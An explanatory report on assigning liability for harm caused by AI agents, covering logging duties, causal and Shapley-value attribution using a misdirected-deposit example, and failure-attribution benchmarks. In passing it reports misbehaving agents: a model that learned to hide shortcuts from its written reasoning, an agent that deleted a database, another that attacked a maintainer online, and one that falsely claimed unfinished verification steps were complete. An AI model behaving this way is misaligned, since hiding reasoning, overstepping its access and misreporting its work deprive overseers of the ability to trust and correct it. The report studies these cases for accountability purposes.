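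Even a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 150 wrong matches if a provider had 10,000 conversations under way at the time. The matches are therefore leads for investigators, and would not by themselves justify suing anyone. The method also fails if the owner runs the model on their own computers, or if the provider hasn't kept its logs.

Searching for a text marker may still identify the account behind an agent after the harm is done. Chocron and colleagues note that any long enough piece of text can serve as a marker if it is unique within the period searched. After Shambaugh, a software maintainer, rejected an agent's code contribution, the agent attacked him in a blog post. The wording of the rejection might have been enough to find the account behind that agent.

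### What does a complete log still miss?

A recorder misses whatever doesn't pass through it, and Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their log can't reveal when an action has bypassed the recorder. For example, if an employee of the firm had phoned the records company and asked it to restore an old entry, the agent's log would contain the incorrect number but not the call.

The firm's log also stops where another company's system begins. It shows that the records tool returned an old number, but not whether the client had reported her new account and an employee had ignored the message. That information is needed to judge how careless the records company was, and only that company has it. Some proposals would fill this gap by requiring logs wherever one company's system hands over to another's.

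The log doesn't show the model's real reasons either. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help an investigator, but this text may leave out what mattered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, because it had partly learned to stop mentioning shortcuts rather than stop taking them.

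Those figures come from one faulty training run, so the rate may differ in other models, but they show that an investigator can't assume a model missed something because its written reasoning doesn't mention it. If the reasoning in the deposit case never mentioned the age of the account number, the model might have overlooked the problem or noticed it and gone ahead. The agent builder and the model developer could prefer different answers. For similar reasons, Bindschaedler and colleagues leave written reasoning out of their recorder and store only the action the model proposed. They add that reasoning varies between models and that providers may forbid customers to log it.

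An agent's later explanation, like the "confession" by PocketOS's agent, is weaker still and is not evidence of why it acted. It might point an investigator to a useful file, but the investigator would then need to check the file. An agent's report that it has finished a task also does not prove that it has. In a small test by Salas, an agent claimed to have completed six steps in checking a new supplier, although one lacked the required evidence. The ordinary setup accepted all six claims, while Matrix kept the unsupported step open.

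Investigators who use AI to read logs may give too much weight to the agent's own statements. Dai and colleagues asked three models to identify which of their quotations had support beyond the agent's own words. The models overstated the share of quotations with such support by 18 to 55 percentage points.

### Who has a legal duty to keep records?

The most specific duties are in the EU's AI Act, but they don't apply yet. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers.

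These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covered quality management. Zhao notes that the European logging standard was still awaiting approval.

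Even when the rules apply, they may not help the client. Returning a deposit isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so neither the firm nor the builder would have a duty under these articles to keep logs. The pharmacy's refill agent is more likely to be covered, because software that helps decide a patient's dose can count as a medical device. But Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute. A log of every refill might satisfy it without showing who had switched off the pharmacist's approval.

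Six months is also short compared with the time people have to sue. Under the EU's Directive 2024/2853, an injured person generally has three years from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the manufacturer. If a patient discovered the cause of her illness after a year, the companies might already have lawfully deleted their logs.

The Directive gives manufacturers a reason to keep logs, although it does not require any company to do so. If the patient shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. A defendant that doesn't comply faces the Directive's presumption of a defect, and a manufacturer without logs would also struggle to rebut the other presumptions. The disclosure rule applies only to the parties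 in the case. If the patient sued only the agent builder, she would have to rely on national rules of evidence to get the pharmacy's records of the disabled approval step.

American law mainly punishes losing evidence after a lawsuit becomes likely. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a party to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic information that it should keep for expected litigation. Suppose the client complains the day after the payment, but the firm's system deletes the agent's log 30 days later because nobody changed its settings. If the log can't be replaced and its loss harms her case, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting her tell the jury about the deletion. The court can tell the jury to assume that the log was unfavorable to the firm, or decide the case against the firm, only if the firm meant to deprive her of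 the evidence.

Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to a log that never existed. A firm that turned off logging would therefore be in a better position under the rule than one that kept a log and carelessly lost it, although a jury might consider turning off logging careless in itself. State courts, which hear many negligence cases, have their own rules.

Singapore's voluntary framework for agents, from IMDA, recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a person or department responsible for it, and focusing monitoring on risky actions such as payments. In 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents whose subjects include identity. NIST's draft templates for public documentation so far cover only data sets and models. According to Zhao, NIST has left whole systems to future work, so the templates have no set place to describe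 a confirmation step.

The IETF's draft has a gap that would matter more in the deposit case. Its minimum list of things to log includes the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient. A log could meet this minimum by recording that the agent requested a payment, even if it left out which account the money was meant for.

### Is it worth the cost and the loss of privacy?

Recording an event takes little computing time or storage. Agent Flight Recorder took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes for a typical event, compared with 20 millionths and 272 bytes for a plain log. At that rate, the eight entries in the deposit case would take up about 4 kilobytes, plus the text of the prompts and outputs. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated that storing hashes for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee blockchain but $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. The second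 recorder that Dai and colleagues built needed more space, storing almost three times as much data as the logs it checked.

Requiring a complete record before an agent may act could create a much bigger problem than storage expenses by blocking legitimate decisions. Salas tested a rule that made Matrix refuse a decision if required documents were missing. On new examples that the rule's author had not written, the rule rejected every file, whether complete or incomplete. A property firm with such a rule might stop returning deposits. It would be safer to log everything and have the agent refuse only in a few clear cases, such as a large payment with no approval.

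Privacy is a stronger objection, because a useful log contains the details people want to protect, such as the client's messages and bank account. Agent Flight Recorder reduces this risk by encrypting the contents of each event with a separate key. The firm could give an investigator the keys to the eight entries about the deposit without exposing other clients' payments. But this depends on the firm's cooperation. A court that obtained the key for a whole batch of events could read everything in it.

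Companies may also have to delete personal data after a time. *aiAuthZ* deals with this by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries but keeping their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. The log would then prove that the records tool had answered at 10:00:05, but would no longer contain the account number. If the records company still had its own copy of the answer, an investigator could hash that copy and compare the result with the hash in the firm's log. If both companies had deleted their copies, the hash would be of little use to the client.

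## Can shares of responsibility be calculated?

The parties could agree on every step of the misdirected deposit and still disagree about how to divide the $90,000. Computer scientists and economists have proposed formulas that turn agreed facts into numbers. One, the degree of responsibility, scores each cause from 0 to 1. Another, the Shapley value, divides the whole loss among the causes.

### The deposit case as a formula

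A structural causal model describes events as variables and uses equations to show how some depend on others. In the deposit case, each variable is 1 if the condition held and 0 if it didn't:

- Q: the client requested her deposit.
- A: the records tool returned the wrong account number.
- P: the agent went ahead with the payment.
- C: the confirmation step was off.

The loss, L, occurred only if all four held. With ∧ standing for "and", the equation is:

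L = Q ∧ A ∧ P ∧ C

To see what would have happened with the right number, an investigator sets A to 0, keeps the other conditions the same and recalculates L, which becomes 0. The equation works in only one direction, so changing L does not change A. If the bank had refunded the client, L would be 0, but the record would still be wrong.

Writing the formula down shows where the parties disagree. For example, if the firm's employee would have approved the payment anyway, the right formula is L = Q ∧ A ∧ P, which no longer includes the disabled check. The mathematics can't settle which formula is right. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) accepts that there may be no single right model, but considers this an advantage because people then argue about how the world works rather than what "cause" means.

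### When is a condition an actual cause?

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl defined an "actual cause" as something that passes the but-for test either in the real situation or in a suitably altered one. In symbols, [X ← x′] L = 0 means that there would have been no loss if X had been x′. A condition X = x is an actual cause of the loss if it meets three requirements:

1. X = x and L = 1 both happened.
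2. There is a set W of other conditions, and a setting w for them, such that:
   - [X ← x′, W ← w] L = 0 for some other value x′. With W altered, changing X prevents the loss.
   - [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] L = 1 for every selection Z′ of the remaining conditions, where z stands for their actual values. With X as it was, altering W doesn't prevent the loss, even if some of the other conditions go back to what they really were.
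3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. Returning a wrong number can be a cause, but returning a wrong number on a Tuesday can't.

In the original deposit case, W can be empty, because changing any one condition prevents the loss. In the variant with two records tools, where the agent uses the older account if they disagree, either wrong record is enough. With B for Tool B's wrong record and ∨ for "or", the formula becomes:

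L = Q ∧ (A ∨ B) ∧ P ∧ C

Changing A alone does not change the loss. But if the investigator first sets B to 0, the loss depends on A, so Tool A's error is a cause. Tool B's error is a cause by the same reasoning. Both errors are also causes under the NESS test.

The last part of the second requirement matters when the agent never calls Tool B because Tool A reports no recent change. The investigator adds a variable that is 1 if the agent received Tool B's wrong number and 0 if it did not. In this case it is 0. To make the loss depend on Tool B, the investigator has to correct Tool A's record. But if the investigator then sets the new variable back to 0, there is no loss, so Tool B's record fails the test.

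Halpern later simplified the definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) by letting investigators hold other conditions fixed only at their actual values. This makes the two errors together the cause in the two-tool case, and each error only part of it. Halpern doesn't think anyone can prove that one definition is right, and judges definitions by how well they handle examples.

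### The degree of responsibility

Under these definitions, something either is a cause or isn't. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give each cause a score of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other conditions that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Something that isn't a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the winner's voters scores 1.

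All four conditions in the original deposit case score 1. In the two-tool case, each wrong record scores 1/2, because the investigator has to correct the other first. The request, the payment and the disabled check still score 1.

These scores aren't shares of the loss. They total 4 in both versions of the deposit case, but the total varies with the facts. When 34 agents overload the ticket website with 30 requests a second each, every agent is necessary and scores 1, for a total of 34. When 50 agents do it, an investigator has to remove 16 others before any one agent becomes necessary, so each scores 1/17 and the total is just under 3. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) use a version of this score in a system for auditing groups of agents, and warn that the degrees "need not sum to one". Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

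The formula is also somewhat arbitrary. Halpern calls it naive and mentions an alternative that halves the score for each change needed. Two duplicate records would still score 1/2 each, but each of the 50 agents would score 1/65,536 instead of 1/17. Chockler and Halpern also consider giving conditions different weights, so that someone who dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch can score higher than someone who adds 100. But if the porch holds only 999 pounds, both loads were necessary and both people still score 1. Weights wouldn't give the conditions in the original deposit case different scores either.

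### The Shapley value

The Shapley value does add up to the whole loss. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and economists first used it to divide a profit that several producers had made together, according to *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). It requires a function v that gives the loss each group of conditions would have produced alone. In the deposit case, v is $90,000 for a group that is sufficient for the loss and $0 for any other group. With n conditions, the share of condition i is:

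φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include condition i, and |S| is the number of conditions in the group. This is the same as adding the conditions one at a time in every possible order, assigning the whole loss in each order to the condition that completes a sufficient group, and averaging the results.

Four conditions can come in 24 orders. In the original case, the last condition always completes the group, and each condition comes last in six orders, so each gets 6/24, or $22,500. The two-tool case has five conditions, which can come in 120 orders. Tool A's error completes the group only if it comes fourth and Tool B's comes fifth. This happens in six orders, so Tool A's error gets 6/120, or $4,500. Tool B's error gets the same, and the other three conditions get $27,000 each.

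| Condition | Degree, one tool | Shapley share, one tool | Degree, two tools | Shapley share, two tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request | 1 | 1/4 ($22,500) | 1 | 3/10 ($27,000) |
| Tool A's wrong record | 1 | 1/4 ($22,500) | 1/2 | 1/20 ($4,500) |
| Tool B's wrong record | | | 1/2 | 1/20 ($4,500) |
| The payment | 1 | 1/4 ($22,500) | 1 | 3/10 ($27,000) |
| The disabled check | 1 | 1/4 ($22,500) | 1 | 3/10 ($27,000) |
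| Total | 4 | 1 ($90,000) | 4 | 1 ($90,000) |

*MACIE* (2025), which applies the Shapley value to groups of AI agents, lists four properties that make it attractive. The shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal shares, anything that never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two losses are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of its shares of the two. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) includes a proof that no other formula satisfies Shapley's axioms. But none of these properties concerns fault, and the results in the table would be hard to defend in court.

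One problem is that a careless company would owe less if its competitors were careless too. If one record is faulty, the records company bears 25% of the loss, but if two are faulty, the two records companies together bear only 10%, because either error could have replaced the other. If the agent consulted ten tools and all ten were wrong, their owners would pay about $315 in total.

The other problem is that the client has to bear part of her own loss although she did nothing wrong. Her share rises from $22,500 to $27,000 when a second company makes a mistake. The degree of responsibility has the same flaw, since her request scores 1 in both cases.

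### How much depends on the setup

Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the Shapley value to cases with more causes than the harm required, such as the two-tool case. The result depends heavily on the function v. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) uses a function that values a group by the fraction of the paths along which harm travels that run entirely through its members. The two-tool case has two paths, one through each wrong record, and both include the other three conditions. Each path accounts for $45,000, divided equally among its four conditions, so each wrong record gets $11,250. Together the two records bear 25%, the same share as a single faulty record did.

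Path counting therefore solves the duplicate-error problem, but it does so by treating each wrong record as responsible for half the loss, even though either one alone would have caused all of it. It also still charges the client $22,500.

An investigator can remove the client from the list of causes by treating her request as background. Halpern's principled way to do this is to consider only alternatives that are at least as normal as what actually happened. Clients normally ask for their deposits back, so a world in which she never asks is less normal, and her request no longer counts as a cause. The wrong record still counts because a correct record would have been more normal. Halpern notes that moral rules and legal standards help to determine what is normal, and worries that this gives whoever builds the model too much freedom. It also means that the investigator has to judge who behaved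 properly before calculating any shares.

There is also an economic reason to leave the client out of the calculation. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* finds that both the NESS test and the Shapley value give careless parties the right incentives to take precautions, essentially because both ensure the victim is fully compensated. That reasoning fails if the client, who is the victim here, bears part of the loss.

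The same accident can also produce different shares, depending on how an investigator divides up the facts. The firm let the agent pay out up to $100,000, and the payment couldn't have gone through without that permission. If the investigator lists the permission as a separate condition, the original case has five necessary conditions, each with a share of $18,000. The firm's total for the permission and the disabled check rises to $36,000, while the records company's share falls from $22,500 to $18,000.

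A Shapley value can also charge a company whose tool the agent never used. When the agent calls Tool B only if Tool A reports a recent change, the loss still follows the formula Q ∧ (A ∨ B) ∧ P ∧ C. A Shapley value based on that formula would charge Tool B's owner $4,500 for a record the agent never read. Du and Chen avoid this kind of mistake by first checking which actions had effects that reached the harm, then scoring only those actions.

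The calculation also grows quickly with the number of conditions. Four conditions form 16 possible groups, and 20 form more than a million. To find out what outcome a group would have produced, an investigator may need a counterfactual replay, a rerun of the trajectory with something changed. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider it hard to link outcomes to earlier actions even for a single agent, and expect it to be harder for several.

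### What did each party know?

Chockler and Halpern deal with knowledge through a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility across all the situations a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely each one seemed:

Blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

In one example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. One rifle has a live bullet, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10 because each had a 1 in 10 chance of firing the live bullet. Blame can also be calculated from what someone should have known. A doctor who never learned about a drug's well-documented side effects has no blame based on what they believed, but a lot based on what they should have known.

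This seems to help the client, who had no reason to expect a stale record and a disabled check. Suppose the firm should have known that one deposit return in 5,000 goes to the wrong account without a check. Then its degree of blame for switching off the check before a given payment is 1/5,000, while the client's is 0 if she assumes the firm checks its payments.

But if she had known the same statistic and known that the check was off, her blame would also be 1/5,000, even though she was entitled to ask for her money and the firm could have left the check on. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, which are central to deciding who was careless.

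The measure is more useful when nobody can tell what caused a harm. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If the neighbor catches a cold that costs $300, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, which suggests damages of $100. By the same calculation, if a model update raised an agent's rate of wrong payments from 20 to 30 in 10,000, the developer would owe $30,000 for each $90,000 error. A court applying the ordinary rule of proof would award nothing, because that rule requires a probability above 50%.

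### Counting only foreseeable harm

Hu and colleagues combine causation and foreseeability in one formula. They count a party's causal contribution, κ (how much less likely the harm would have been without that party's decisions), only if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm:

ρ(party) ∝ κ(party) × F(party)

Here ρ is the party's share, ∝ means "is proportional to", and F is 1 if the harm was foreseeable to the party and 0 if it wasn't. Anyone who made a foreseeable contribution must get some share. The parties' shares and an institutional residue add up to 1. The residue falls on bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, certification, monitoring or compensation but failed to.

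Because the client couldn't have foreseen the loss, her share is 0, which solves one of the two problems. If only the records company, the agent builder and the firm could have foreseen it, each has a κ of 1 and they bear equal shares. Hu and colleagues also calculate κ for each party as a whole, so listing the firm's decisions separately doesn't increase its share.

The formula handles duplicate errors worse than the Shapley value does. In the two-tool case, the loss is certain with or without Tool A's error, so Tool A's κ is 1 − 1 = 0. Tool B's κ is also 0. The two records companies therefore pay nothing, and the builder and the firm bear the whole loss. The but-for test has the same well-known flaw. The table shows how each method treats the client and the records companies, assuming no institutional residue.

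| Method | Client, one faulty record | Client, two faulty records | Records company, one faulty record | Both records companies together, two faulty records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $22,500 | $27,000 | $22,500 | $9,000 |
| Shapley value without the request | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Path counting without the request | $0 | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |

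Path counting with a foreseeability test would therefore avoid both problems in this example. But it would still give the three careless parties equal shares in the original case, even if one had ignored the client's messages for a year and another had made a reasonable but mistaken design choice. F is only 0 or 1, so it doesn't measure how careless anyone was.

The size of the residue is also unclear. In the original case, three shares of $30,000 with no residue satisfy the conditions, but so do three shares of $27,000 with a residue of $9,000. The client couldn't collect that $9,000 unless some institution had a legal duty to pay it.

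### Who sets the weights?

Hu and colleagues also propose scoring each party on several dimensions, such as standards, professional practice and regulation, and combining the scores with weights. The result can depend on the weights. Suppose the records company scores 0.6 on standards and 0.2 on practice, the firm scores 0.2 and 0.6, and the builder scores 0.2 on both. If standards count for 75% and practice for 25%, the records company bears $45,000 and the firm $27,000. Reversing the weights swaps the two amounts.

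Hu and colleagues leave the weights to "domain-specific governance" and argue that open disagreement about them is better than value judgments hidden inside a formula. That is a reasonable argument for writing the weights down, but it doesn't settle who should choose them. Their proposal has the parties set the weights before deployment. In the deposit case, the companies could negotiate weights that suit them, much as they do with liability caps, and the client would have no say.

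A firm might also try to shift part of the loss to its users by warning them about risks. Hu and colleagues treat a user's share as negligible unless the user authorized the action or received meaningful information about the risk. They add that the rules shouldn't require more technical knowledge than a reasonable user has, so a sentence buried in the firm's terms of service shouldn't be enough.

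In a worked example from Hu and colleagues, a monitor flags a web agent's poorly chosen search and its later switch to an outside search engine. They link the search to the developer of the agent's search skill and the switch to the platform operator, but they don't calculate anyone's share, which would require the weights.

### What a court's percentages measure

When a court divides fault 40%, 35% and 25%, the differences come mainly from comparing how badly each company behaved, not from estimating any of these quantities. In the original deposit case, the causal measures produce a tie because every careless party was necessary for the whole loss. Du and Chen report separately whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference and what the harm cost. They intend the results to inform a legal judgment, not replace it.

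Calculation can be more useful when one party caused only part of the loss. Suppose a faulty agent deletes a shop's orders, and the shop loses $30,000 before anyone could have restored them. The hosting company then carelessly delays the recovery, and the shop loses another $60,000. The hosting company had no part in the first $30,000, so the agent builder bears all of it. Both companies were necessary for the other $60,000, so the ordinary Shapley value splits it equally. The builder therefore pays $60,000 in total, and the hosting company pays $30,000.

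A weighted Shapley value can also reflect fault. If a court considers the hosting company three times as blameworthy as the builder, it assigns $45,000 of the $60,000 to the hosting company and $15,000 to the builder, and each company pays $45,000 in total. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this is the mathematical counterpart of the third Restatement's two-step approach, which divides the loss by causation where possible and then by responsibility. They think such methods are needed because courts don't always follow clear and consistent principles.

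The formula narrows the range of divisions, but the court still has to choose one. Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, call a judgment acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. In the shop's case, the hosting company could object to paying more than $60,000, but the court could choose any amount up to that. In the original deposit case, each of the three careless companies was necessary for the whole $90,000, so any division among them is acceptable, including the court's 40%, 35% and 25%. The formula would produce those figures only if someone entered them as weights.

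## How accurate are automated methods at finding who caused a failure?

Every formula for dividing the $90,000 requires an agreed list of causes. Researchers have built automated tools to help find those causes in long trajectories. By late 2026, the best tools usually identified the right agent, but they found the exact step in only about half of short logs and fewer than two in five long ones.

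### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 logs of failed tasks from systems in which several AI agents work together. One agent might plan the work while another checks the results. In each log, the benchmark's creators labeled one step, and the agent that took it, as the cause of the failure. They chose the earliest step at which one correction would have turned failure into success. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, according to Du and Chen.

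Those results came from model judges, which are AI models that read a log and name a culprit. Newer models make better judges. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on Who&When's short logs, which average 9 steps, and its long ones, which average 29. Anthropic's Opus 5 named the right agent in 67% of the short logs and 82% of the long ones. The best scores for naming the right step were 52% on short logs, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and 39% on long logs, from Opus 4.8. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. The 39% is therefore 11 correct answers, and small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better than another.

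Many of these failures also have more than one plausible culprit. Du and Chen found that in 58.7% of Who&When's logs, an agent responsible for verifying or coordinating the work stayed silent during the labeled error, but the label did not name that agent. In the deposit case, Who&When's definition would attribute the failure to the wrong record because it was the earliest error in the trajectory. A tool that named the skipped confirmation step would get no credit, even though confirming would also have saved the money.

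### Fuller logs and different labels

Finding who caused a failure is difficult partly because logs are incomplete. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in Who&When for this reason. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems, with the agents' inputs, settings and tool outputs. Each run comes with a working copy of the system, so an investigator can run the system again.

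With these full logs, the best log-reading method identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. When the researchers removed the inputs and information about the system's setup, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. Finding the exact step therefore depends heavily on details such as the full prompt, which OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out. The scores were also lower, at 59.1% and 26.1%, when the method was not given the correct answer to the failed task.

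Even experts disagreed about some of the labels. Their first-round agreement on TraceElephant's failures was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. They settled uncertain cases by discussion, so a tool can lose points for an answer that one of the experts initially gave.

The two benchmarks also define the culprit differently. Suppose the property firm's confirmation step was on, but a second AI agent performed it and approved the wrong account. Under Who&When's definition, the culprit would still be the wrong record. Under TraceElephant's, it would be the checking agent, because Chen and colleagues treat a mistake as recoverable until whoever is responsible for catching it fails to. Both answers are reasonable, but tools trained on the two benchmarks could attribute the same failure to different companies.

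### High scores for the wrong reasons

Some methods identify the type of error before the agent responsible. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) turns each known type of error into a statement, such as "An agent deviated from the specified task requirements". A model decides whether the whole log supports the statement, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and names the responsible agents only for supported statements. This helps with errors that don't show up in any one agent's messages, such as two agents working from contradictory assumptions.

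The researchers tested VerifyMAS on Aegis-Bench, where more than one agent can be at fault. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a tool finds most of the faulty agents and wrongly blames few others. VerifyMAS scored between 42 and 54 out of 100 at naming the faulty agents with models without special training, and about 60 to 62 with specially trained ones. The best scores for naming both the agent and its type of error were only 7.6 and 12.2.

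Even for naming agents, a score near 50 on Aegis is weak evidence that a tool can tell guilty agents from innocent ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that a program that blames every agent scores 49.2 on Aegis, while GPT-4.1 scores 50.0. If only exactly correct lists of culprits count, the program gets 1.5% right and GPT-4.1 gets 20.7%. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Qiao and colleagues, since GPT-4.1 on its own scored only 37.5 in their tests.

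Planted errors can also inflate scores by leaving clues that real errors would not. The 12,326 failures in the *Who&When Pro* benchmark come from runs that originally succeeded. Its creators replayed the start of each run exactly, then inserted an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept only the errors that turned success into failure, which gives the labels better causal support than an expert's opinion.

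Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step without comparing it with the others. Using only the agents' written reasoning, it found the planted error in 95.2% of runs of an agent system called smolagents. It also found the error in all 311 runs of another system, ALFAgent, while GPT-4.1, which read each run in full, found it in 58.8%.

ALFAgent's reasoning also stopped at the planted error in almost every run. Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored nearly 100% because they had learned to detect where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

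A method's accuracy can depend on whether the errors in the test were planted or occurred naturally. On a benchmark with both kinds, a word-based classifier found 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Lawsuits concern natural errors, so a lawyer who hears that a tool is 99% accurate should ask which kind it was tested on. Training on planted errors can still help: the small model *AgenTracer*, trained partly on them, beat much larger models on Who&When by up to 18%.

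### How counterfactual replay works

Someone who only reads a log has to guess what would have happened otherwise, but counterfactual replay can test it. The system that Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes works roughly as follows:

1. Record what the model received at each step, what it did and what its tools returned.
2. Choose a step and keep everything before it the same.
3. Change that step, for example by replacing a tool's output, forcing a different action or letting the same model decide again.
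4. Let the agent continue from there, using simulated tools so that the replay has no real effects.
5. Repeat this many times, and compare how often the harm occurs with and without the change.

In the deposit case, an investigator could replace the old account number with the current one and replay the case 100 times. If the money reached the client every time, that would be strong evidence that the wrong record was a but-for cause. The investigator could then restore the old number and let the model decide again whether to pay. If the model paid in 90 of 100 replays and asked the client a question in the other 10, the loss would have depended partly on chance, but the model would usually have made the same payment.

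A single replay could mislead the investigator. If the model happened to ask a question that time, the investigator might credit whatever change they had just made. Even ten replays would leave the true payment rate uncertain. If nine ended in payment, a standard 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 60% to 98%. With 90 payments in 100 replays, it would run from 83% to 94%.

Replay also requires working copies of the tools. Shah used simulated tools and did not try to handle real ones with lasting effects. To replay the deposit case, someone would have to simulate the records tool and the payment service accurately, and the other side could dispute the simulation.

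### When a replay differs from the original

Variation between runs can make a harmless step look like a cause. Suppose the investigator replays the run 100 times from the step where the model requested the client's record. The model makes the same request each time, but it also has to decide again about the payment, and in 10 of the replays it asks a question. The record request then appears to matter as much as the payment decision. Shah avoids this mistake by choosing the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference, which here is the payment decision.

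That rule finds only one step, so it doesn't work for joint causes. If a harm requires two errors and the investigator leaves one of them unchanged, the other seems fully responsible. Shah uses the Shapley value for such cases. In one test, two jointly necessary steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant step received about 0. These figures were close to correct, but they came from a small artificial model whose causes Shah had chosen, not from a real agent failure.

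Companies that host AI models often can't reproduce an output exactly, even at the setting meant to remove randomness, because the arithmetic can vary slightly with how many other requests a computer is processing. Shah found that a model running locally, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, did replay exactly. PocketOS's agent ran on a model that Anthropic hosts, so replaying the database deletion would likely give only probabilities.

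The tools and data around the model can also differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved a test environment in 24 states, restored several copies of each and carried out the same fixed plan in every copy, without using an AI model. Copies of the same state always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. Restoring that position removed every difference.

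An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have trusted them. Comparing the final results wouldn't have exposed the problem either, because all the runs received the same grade. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore say that anyone who attributes a failure by replay should measure how closely an unedited replay matches the original run. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

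Replay has so far improved accuracy only modestly in realistic tests. Chen and colleagues used replay to check candidate culprits on TraceElephant, which raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the responsible step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the responsible agent.

### How Audita reaches a finding

Du and Chen designed Audita mainly for groups of robots directed by AI models. It combines replay with a secure record and explicit duties. Each participant signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect it intends. In the deposit case, a payment request that listed the records tool's output would show where the account number came from, even if the client's lease contained the same number.

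Audita then filters out commands that never took effect. In one simulated accident, two programs each tell a robot to speed up. Either command would be enough to cause the accident, but a lock stops one command from taking effect. The messages are identical to those in an accident where both commands work, so anyone who reads only the messages must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Audita checks which effects occurred, so it does not count the program with the blocked command as a cause.

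Audita gives each remaining cause a degree of responsibility and checks it by replay. If removing a cause doesn't reduce the risk of harm by at least a set amount, Audita leaves that cause out of the results. It reports duty, breach, causation and harm separately, and finds a party culpable only if the party both breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

The table shows how this could work in the deposit case. It assumes that the client had reported her new account and that the companies had registered the listed duties before the payment. The harm is $90,000 in every row.

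| Party | Registered duty | Breach? | Degree of responsibility | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | None | No | 1 | A cause, but not culpable |
| Records company | Return the newest number it has received | Yes | 1 | Culpable |
| Model developer | None | No | 1 | A cause, but not culpable |
| Agent builder | Follow the firm's payment settings | No | 1 | A cause, but not culpable |
| Firm | Confirm payments over $50,000 | Yes | 1 | Culpable |

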